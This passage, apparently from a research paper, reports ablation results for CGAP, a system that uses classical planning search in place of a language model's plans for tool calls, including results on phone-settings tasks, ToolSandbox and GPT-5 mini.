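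About half of CGAP's improvement over the ordinary agent comes from replacing the language model's plans with search, and the rest from its other parts. Some of the loss without search may have occurred because only one correction was allowed, so a second invalid plan ended the attempt.

Delete effects clearly mattered only in the phone-settings tasks, where one call can switch off something that a later call needs. The other three sets of tasks had no delete effects in their action models, so a planner can ignore delete effects there with little loss.

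Shrestha and colleagues wrote the rules for the phone settings by hand, so CGAP might have won only because it had more information. To test the effect of the action model by itself, they gave the ordinary agent the same rules as notes in its prompt. Its score rose from 62.8 to 79.6, compared with 98.4 for CGAP. Knowing the rules closed about half the gap, and the rest depended on how the system used them.

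Search made much less difference with GPT-5 mini, a stronger model. Replacing search with the language model's plans changed the scores by at most 4.8 points, and only the change on ToolSandbox was statistically clear. GPT-5 mini still scored 5 to 14 points higher with CGAP than as an ordinary agent, so it benefited mainly from the other parts of the system. These plans are shorter than those in the contest with classical planners, and the result may not hold for long plans.

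The classical planner can also determine that no sequence of calls that CGAP permits will satisfy a request, which language models rarely do when they plan alone. This conclusion holds only for the action model the program built from the tool descriptions. If a description omits one of a tool's outputs, the planner may report that a request is impossible when the tool could have satisfied it.
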